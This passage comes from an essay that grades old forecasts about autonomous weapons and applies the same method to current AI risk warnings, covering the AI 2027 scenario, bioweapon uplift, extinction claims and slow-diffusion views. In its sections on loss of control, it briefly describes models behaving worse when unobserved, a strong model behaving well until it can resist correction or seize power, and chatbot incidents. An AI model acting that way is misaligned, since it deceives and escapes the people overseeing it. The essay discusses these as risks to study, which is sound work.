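On the strict reading, seven claims got zero for timing. Six of them dated a development earlier than it came, if it came at all, and only Sharkey's 50-year forecast was too late. The two claims with full marks gave loose dates, "short-to-medium term" and the next decade, which are easier to hit but less useful to anyone deciding when to act.

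Precise dates may also be a poor fit for this subject. In his winter 2008 article, Sharkey warned that autonomous weapons would arrive with little notice because armies would probably deploy them "piecemeal". That is roughly what happened. Software first took over the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, then began pointing out targets, and now some jammed drones reportedly look for a target themselves. People who accept this whole sequence can still differ by several years on when autonomous weapons arrived.

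In the table, only Sharkey predicted that something would stay impossible for decades, and one example isn't enough to tell whether such predictions are usually wrong.

### Newspaper wording and journal wording

Which kind of source better predicted what would happen depends on the reading. Claims in newspapers, press releases and reported talks average 0.60 on the strict reading and 1.00 on the lenient one, while those in academic and military journals average 0.81 and 0.80. These figures leave out the claim about remote operators, which appeared in both kinds of source. The journals did better on timing, averaging 0.67 on the strict reading and 0.83 on the lenient one, against 0 and 0.33 for the other sources, but each of these timing averages comes from only three claims.

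All the public claims are also Noel Sharkey's, so the comparison can't show whether a difference is due to writing for newspapers or to Sharkey himself.

Comparing what the same person told different audiences avoids that problem, but the two available cases give opposite results. Sharkey's 2012 journal article allowed for limited progress within fifty years, which has held up better than the "at least 50 years" that a reporter took from his talk. Arkin sounded more certain in a journal than in The New York Times, and the evidence so far fits his newspaper wording better.

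Ridicule was no guide either. The Register made fun of the £250 drone, which turned out to be one of Sharkey's better claims.

### Claims about machines and claims about people

Sharkey's claim about the price of a drone and Arkin's about recognising objects are the only purely technical claims with a score for how they turned out. They average 0.75, but two scores are too few to show whether technical claims did better than claims about behaviour.

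Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than forecasts about physical ones. The failed goals for aircraft and vehicles fit that result, but those goals were also the official timetables, so their promoters' optimism would explain the failures equally well.

Claims about the machines are much easier to check than claims about their effects, because investigators can take a drone apart and anyone can look up its price. Nobody has made the comparisons needed to test the strict versions of the claims about remote killing, readiness to use force and accidental war, so those warnings are untested rather than failed.

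### What nearly everyone missed

The averages don't account for omissions. Most of the forecasters left out all or nearly all of four developments that did much to shape the war in Ukraine.

Most of the warnings attributed the push for autonomy to speed, cost or a shortage of soldiers. Sparrow was the main exception, because he also mentioned that the link between a weapon and its operator could be jammed. By 2016 specialists were well aware of this problem, and Sauer put the vulnerable link first in his list of reasons to want autonomous weapons.

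Hardly anyone foresaw that a cable could solve the same problem. Singer recalled that earlier ground robots trailed long fibre-optic wires, and joked that "Any enemy with a pair of scissors could take them out." That was a fair comment on those robots, but a cable behind a flying drone is harder to reach and needs to last only one flight. Choussat (2026) writes that such drones can now fly up to 40 kilometres from their pilots.

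*Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* shows that Sharkey noticed the market for hobby parts in 2008, though he expected military laboratories to lead. In 2016 Horowitz counted more than ninety armed forces and armed groups with drones, but fewer than a dozen with armed drones. Hobby aircraft gave the rest a cheap way to get armed drones. Scientific American describes how people in Ukraine modified Chinese quadcopters to watch the enemy and drop grenades.

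None of the claims in the table depended on a long war between industrial states. Altmann came closest, because he worried about stability between states, but he focused on how a war might start, not on how many drones two countries could build once it had started.

Sharkey and Arkin disagreed about whether robots would become able to recognise targets, but neither expected the breakthrough to come from software that learned from labelled pictures.

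The warnings did not anticipate a war like the one in Ukraine, which explains some of their other omissions. Insurgents rarely had jammers that could cover a whole front, so writers thinking of Iraq and Afghanistan had less reason to worry about lost signals. The war in Ukraine also turned hobby drones into an industry and supplied hours of combat footage for training software. But it doesn't explain why writers failed to foresee computer vision based on machine learning, which came from civilian research ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

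### Four later warnings

Warnings from 2012 to 2020 offer a partial check on these patterns, because the patterns were not drawn from them. They mostly support the patterns, though the check isn't blind because the outcomes are already known. Forecasts based on cheap parts did well, and claims that autonomous weapons were decades away did badly. The largest scenarios, which needed governments or terrorists to behave in particular ways, have not come true.

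*Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report of November 2012, said that fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. This was literally right, because "within" includes any earlier date, but it was too late as an estimate of when to expect them. The 30 percent margin that Fye and colleagues used would move a forecast of 2032 back to 2026, a year after Ukraine first described Russia's V2U, and a forecast of 2042 would still be too late. Human Rights Watch (2012) was closer to the truth in an article for the public at about the same time, which spoke of a "matter of years not decades", apparently about the same weapons.

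The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) recalls that when he was preparing to address diplomats in Geneva in 2015, Human Rights Watch and 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize were still saying autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's defence ministry thought some autonomy was "probably achievable now".

He also gives a good reason for the gap. A self-driving car can't be allowed to make mistakes, but an army may be satisfied with a weapon that works 80 percent of the time and can send three if one isn't enough. Human Rights Watch doubted that such weapons could obey the law of war, and a machine that could may well be decades away, but armies didn't have to wait for one before using less capable weapons.

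In July 2015 Russell and other AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The letter, reproduced by Stop Killer Robots (2015), described these weapons as feasible "within years, not decades". It gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria, and explicitly excluded remotely piloted drones. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists 34,378 signatures.

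The letter gets full marks for feasibility and probably for timing. By 2020 the Kargu-2's maker was advertising much of the necessary technology, though the first credible reports of drones choosing targets in combat came later. (Russell treats Libya as an established case and writes that Kargus hunted people "autonomously", a word the UN panel did not use in that sentence.)

The signatories also predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and would eventually reach terrorists. They reasoned that the weapons need no costly or rare materials. This already describes small drones with human pilots well. It isn't yet true of autonomous weapons, but the signatories gave no date for their prediction.

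Two years later Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an arms manufacturer shows off a tiny drone that finds and kills a chosen person, and unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against politicians and students. He showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017. The Russian ambassador objected, "Such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years!" He may still be right if he meant miniature drones like the film's, but if he meant any weapon that picks its own targets, Russia itself probably had one within eight years. Sharkey's 50-year forecast had the same ambiguity.

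The best-known critic was Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed, according to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), but rejected four assumptions:

- **Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.** None is known to have done so. Russia and Ukraine make millions of small drones, but mainly to attack soldiers and equipment.
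- **There would be no effective defence.** Scharre said that chicken wire would stop the film's drones, and Ukraine now hangs nets over miles of road. Choussat puts losses of some types of drone at 75 percent before they reach a target. Enough get through to cause most of the casualties, so Scharre was right that defences would exist but made the problem sound easier than it is.
- **Governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists.** This was partly true. Iran gave attack drones to its allies, and other groups made their own from parts that no government controlled. Scharre himself thought it was too late to stop terrorists turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.
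- **Terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.** No group is known to have launched thousands of drones at once.

Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018. In a passage quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become "scalable weapons of mass destruction" and that an arms race would shift power from states to armed groups. Co-author Max Tegmark, a physicist, imagined a million killer drones leaving the back of one truck, according to War on the Rocks.

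Actual attacks were much smaller. That winter, rebels in Syria sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base. The drones followed preset GPS coordinates, so they resembled the machine Sharkey described in 2008 more closely than the piloted drones in Ukraine do.

In his final contribution, Scharre took the Syrian attack as a sign that more would follow, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and that drones would eventually cooperate in swarms. But he thought it unlikely that armed groups could cause mass destruction. His predictions have been more accurate than the film's, except for the swarms, which remain rare. DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) judged that by December 2024 the war in Ukraine had not produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper.

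Scharre also noted that he and Russell agreed about what was technically possible. In CNAS (2018), he attributed their disagreement to "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". Eight years later, their shared claims about feasibility have held up, but the film's depiction of how governments and terrorists would behave mostly hasn't.

The last warning is a 2020 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts. He listed technologies he thought would matter in a conventional war in about 2040, to show how much a 20-year lead could be worth. He wrote that he had no official expertise and would probably delete a third of the list if he became an expert.

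His predictions about drones came true early. He expected small exploding drones to become a major weapon and armies to hang nets against them, and Ukraine and Russia were doing both within five years. He also expected civilian trucks to carry drones close to their targets, and in June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks at air bases deep inside Russia. But he overestimated the price, calling $10,000 per drone conservative when a basic FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. He also expected submarine drones to threaten shipping, but Ukraine's greatest successes at sea came from surface boats. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, one of them, under human control, shot down two Russian fighter jets in May 2025.

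Kokotajlo has updated the post as events matched its predictions, which makes its record look better than it is. Much of the rest of the list, such as bomb-carrying balloons and rockets that land troops in battle, hasn't happened, but the predictions run to 2040. Swarms that fight without pilots haven't replaced infantry either. But one commenter's prediction that the military would change even less between 2020 and 2040 than in the previous twenty years already looks wrong.

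The post also left out jamming. When a reader pointed out other gaps, Kokotajlo replied that he had considered mentioning jamming and didn't know why he hadn't.

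## What this record says about judging AI risk warnings today

The same grading rules work on recent warnings about AI in general, although most of their deadlines have not passed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates two dangers that such warnings often combine. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in the worst case people lose control of it. Nearly all the robot warnings were about weapons that people would choose to build and fire, so they are a better guide to misuse than to loss of control.

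### *AI 2027* and its authors' marks

The most detailed warning that gives dates is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It describes a fictional company that automates its programming, then its research, and during 2027 develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo also wrote the 2020 post that predicted drone developments well. He and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but that a later date was more likely than not.

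*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which two of the story's writers published in February 2026, compares the story with events. The last row below comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
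| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the story, so a step that takes ten months there would really take about fifteen. By August 2026 their estimate was 70 to 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of that rise may be because they had stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor one for SWE-bench.

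One comparison looks much worse. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the programming tasks it can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. At the story's speed, the original model had AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. In October Todd thought AI was on track for tasks of about six hours. The model's curve gets very steep, so this twentyfold gap may amount to a delay of months, but a reader who saw only "70 to 90 percent" would not know about it.

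*AI 2027* was least accurate about politics. In its story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede has not happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in an earlier Kokotajlo scenario also held up better than the political and cultural ones, most of which were wrong. The film *Slaughterbots* was also weaker on politics than on technology.

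In November the forecasters became more alarmed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of the story. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

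That relies heavily on one estimate. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.4-fold speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had put the chance of an effect as large as 1.7 at under 4 percent, so either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high.

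The main claim can't be judged before the end of 2027. It would be right if a company had by then handed its research over to AI and gone on to build a superintelligence, and outsiders could confirm this. If companies were still competing to hire human researchers in 2028, at least the date would be wrong.

### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a large biological attack. The three years ended in July 2026.

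Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved models into higher categories of biological risk, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counts this in favour of a similar forecast. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most biosecurity experts did not expect AI to match a team of expert virologists on a test about laboratory problems until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The 46 experts and 22 forecasters in the study thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

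But a company may raise a risk category because it can't rule the danger out, and a test of knowledge doesn't show whether a beginner could grow a virus. Similarly, drone vision software could pass a recognition test without being able to judge who was a civilian. Amodei is also hard to prove wrong because he predicted a risk. He was right and on time if the danger only had to become serious enough for companies to act on. A stricter reading, that AI must really supply everything an attacker lacks, can't yet be tested in public. Trials in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI would provide some evidence on that stricter reading.

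### Losing control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the starkest warning of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They gave no date, and nobody has built a superintelligence, so no part of the claim can be judged.

The prediction that a superintelligence built by roughly today's methods would kill everyone can never be confirmed, because nobody would be left to confirm it. It could be disproved if somebody built one and people were still alive and in charge decades later. Until then, the best available tests are of weaker claims about weaker systems, such as whether models behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and whether that becomes rarer or more common as models improve.

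One such claim can now be checked. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its alarming forecasts, predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly provoked it, but the AI Futures Project lists the incident as a potential counterexample, so the scenario may have been too optimistic on this point.

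### *AI as Normal Technology*

The best-known reassuring forecast about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but think the change will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as it was with electricity. They argue that inventing a method takes much less time than building products on it, and that firms then have to reorganise before they gain much.

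This has held up so far. Todd expects much faster change in the long run, but he agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. He reports that workers were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is still low but above the 4 percent that most forecasters had expected.

A couple of uneventful years are weak support for a claim about decades. Hobby drones also had an uneventful decade before the war in Ukraine turned them into an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor would be clearly wrong if, for example, output per worker in the United States grew by more than 5 percent a year for several years before 2035. They would be right about the cause as well as the timing if AI could do most office work by 2030 and growth stayed ordinary for another decade.

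The table grades all four sources the same way as the robot forecasts, with a question mark for anything that cannot yet be tested.

| Claim | What | When | How much | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: programming agents work more like employees in 2025 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's revenue in 2025 and 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
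| *AI 2027*: no more extreme chatbot incidents by late 2025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| *AI 2027*: automated research leads to superintelligence in 2027 | ? | ? | – | ? |
| Amodei: AI can supply the missing pieces of a biological attack | ? / 1 | ? / 1 | – | – |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence kills everyone | ? | – | ? | ? |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: transformation takes decades | 1 so far | ? | – | ? |

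The claims that have been graded are mostly the less important ones. A reader who saw that *AI 2027* was right about programming agents and revenue might give its ending more credit than those forecasts support.

### How well people have forecast AI

The largest scored test of such judgements began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October and brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants answered 172 questions. In 2025 the organisers scored the 38 that had known answers, and reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

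Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
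| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters were further off, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

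The institute now runs a regular panel, and its spring 2026 survey shows that forecasters are still struggling to keep up with AI progress. The panel predicted the length of the longest programming task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR credited a new Anthropic model with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. People who had also answered in 2025 now expected AI to matter more by 2040, and superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts.

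Todd's scoring of forecasts over 18 months supports the same conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, AI experts had made a smaller error in the same direction, and AI company leaders had expected slightly too much progress. This result favors his own public argument that human-level AI might come by 2030, but he also reported that one of his own forecasts was wrong. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

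Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected the best SWE-bench score to be 88 percent by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that it was 81 percent.

Recent results in mathematics, like Sharkey's 50-year estimate, count against forecasts of "not for decades". Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In both cases, people who knew a field's present limits well misjudged how long those limits would last, at least for tasks with a clear right answer. The pattern probably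 looks stronger now than it will in 2050, because a forecast of "not for decades" can be proved wrong within a few years but can't be proved right until the decades have passed.

None of this shows whose view of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions doesn't help choose between these figures, because the institute found practically no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

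### Making a vague warning gradeable

Many AI warnings can't be scored at all because of how their authors worded them. Grey and Segerie, for example, write that one motivated person with AI "could potentially accomplish what previously required teams of experts and significant resources". This may well be true and important, but no event could show it to be false. It takes six decisions to turn it into a forecast:

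1. **Pick one harm.** Grey and Segerie have biology, hacking and weapons in mind. Hacking is the easiest to grade because it happens often and investigators can reconstruct it.
2. **Say who does it.** "A single motivated actor" becomes one person who has never worked in computer security.
3. **Set a size.** The attack must stop a hospital, power company or water company from working normally for at least 24 hours.
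4. **Describe AI's part.** Investigators must conclude that AI did work the attacker could not have done alone. Otherwise any criminal who had used a chatbot would count.
5. **Name a judge and a date.** A court or a national cybersecurity agency must have said so publicly by 31 December 2028.
6. **Replace "could potentially" with a probability.** The figure should be the author's own. Here it is 60 percent, purely as an illustration.

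The result is this forecast: "There is a 60 percent chance that by 31 December 2028 a court or national cybersecurity agency will report that one person with no professional security experience used AI to disrupt a hospital, power company or water company for at least 24 hours, and could not have done it without AI."

The new sentence is narrower than the warning it came from. It would be false if two amateurs carried out the attack together, or if a lone amateur did and was never caught. An author could publish a looser version beside it that covers any group of up to five people and any serious disruption. The author should also say in advance what to conclude if companies prevent such attacks by restricting their models, since the forecast might then have failed because the warning worked.

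### Where the comparison with armed robots holds

The most successful robot forecasts started from what somebody stood to gain. AI companies are much like the states Sparrow described, because each fears what happens if a rival develops the technology first. *AI 2027* imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of the others. By early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published it, put the real lead at zero to two months, and a company with such a small lead has more to lose by stopping for extra safety tests.

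AI also seems to be getting cheaper and easier to copy, as robot weapons did. Sharkey said robot weapons would be easy to copy, and he was right, because they could be built from hobby parts. In 2024, *Situational Awareness* predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2027 and that freely downloadable models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the second prediction as the essay's one clear error. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the leading American ones by one measure, though its authors suspect the true gap is larger. This is worrying for any safety plan that depends on a few companies keeping dangerous abilities to themselves.

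Law is slow in both cases. The UN's experts on autonomous weapons will report in 2028, fifteen years after states first agreed to discuss the subject. If the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is even roughly right, AI will have taken over AI research by then. National governments can act faster than a body that needs Russia and the United States to agree, so this comparison applies better to treaties than to ordinary regulation.

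The robot record could mislead readers about timelines that critics borrow from a technology's promoters. Congress and the Army set dates for unmanned vehicles that were about a decade too early, so a critic who trusted them looked foolish. *AI 2027* also opens with promoters' dates, from the heads of three AI companies. But company leaders came closest of all in Todd's comparison, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. A reader who discounted AI companies' dates as heavily as the Pentagon's would have been badly wrong since 2025. It still makes sense to ask what outsiders can check, and METR's redacted report shows that they often can't check much.

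### Where it breaks down

The half of the record that did best is the least useful for judging the AI warning with the highest stakes, which is loss of control. Armies want drones to kill people and pay for drones that do it well, but no company wants to lose control of its AI. We can therefore predict from incentives that companies will build more capable systems and perhaps cut corners, but not what those systems will do. That depends on technical facts about training, which we can't learn from the history of drones. The closest robot forecast is Sparrow's warning of accidental war, which nobody would choose either, and on a strict reading that forecast still has no grade.

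Drones also gave their makers many chances to learn. When the gun on a SWORDS robot moved by itself, the Army held the machines back, and the next failure was no worse. Some sceptics expect the same of AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the argument that AI will "fail in not extinction-level ways before they fail in extinction-level ways", which would give people time to fix the causes. They reply that this is not guaranteed, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail. Both men side firmly against the sceptics throughout their survey, but this reply requires only that an extinction-level failure could come first.

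The disagreement is about whether small failures resemble large ones. If weak models hide their mistakes for the same reason that a strong model would seize power, engineers can study the weak models to prevent the larger failure. But a strong model might behave well until it can resist correction, in which case the earlier record would be falsely reassuring. Grey and Segerie add that nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe.

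As with accidental war, a long period without an existential catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 1 percent a year, ten years would still pass without a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time.

AI may also advance faster than drones did. Drones do not design better drones, so their makers needed three years and a war to go from thousands of drones to millions. If METR is right, AI is already helping to build its successors. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects something similar in about 2050. The panel's date would leave plenty of time to collect a good set of graded forecasts, but anyone who accepts the earlier date can't wait for one.

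### The price of missed and false alarms

A warning can be improbable and still deserve action. Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that would remove one tenth of the risk of extinction from AI this century. With 8 billion people alive, the calculation is:

Expected deaths prevented = probability of extinction × 0.1 × 8 billion

Suppose the measure also slows AI research in general, so that some medicines arrive later and 5 million more people die. The tenth and the 5 million are invented, but the probabilities come from the 2022 tournament.

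| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 3 million | 24 million |
| Deaths caused by delay | 5 million | 5 million |
| Net expected lives saved | −2 million | 19 million |

The measure is worth taking if the probability of extinction is above about 0.6 percent. That is far below what anyone would call likely, and a grader would almost certainly record that the warning had not come true. The threshold falls between the two groups' estimates, and their short-run accuracy gives no good reason to prefer either. The threshold would be much lower if future generations were counted, and higher if the measure removed less than a tenth of the risk. There is less evidence for the one-tenth figure than for any other number in the table.

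Without the row for delay, the calculation would justify almost any precaution, because the harm from a large enough disaster is still a large number when multiplied by a tiny probability. People judging a warning have to weigh it against other warnings and against the harm that precautions do.

For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined how often governments act on alarms that turn out to be false. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that was not real. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or governments had never regulated it.

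One of the four was swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an American army base, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave a small number of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Missed warnings have killed far more people. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999.

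The finding supports taking warnings seriously, but four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate for warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already complained about. Most involved hazards such as chemicals, where scientists could measure some harm before regulators acted. Such a list would rarely include warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing. There is no comparable evidence yet of harm from superintelligence, so the false-alarm rate for warnings about it could be much higher.

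The swine flu case also suggests a cheaper way to act on an uncertain warning. Some scientists at the time favoured making the vaccine, storing it and waiting to see whether the disease spread. Governments could similarly pay now for the means to inspect data centres and pause large training runs, and write down in advance what evidence would make them use those powers, as exactly as the hacking forecast above. This would cost relatively little if the warning were wrong. If it were right, the evidence would have to appear early enough for governments to act, just as a stored vaccine helps only if nurses can give injections faster than the disease spreads.
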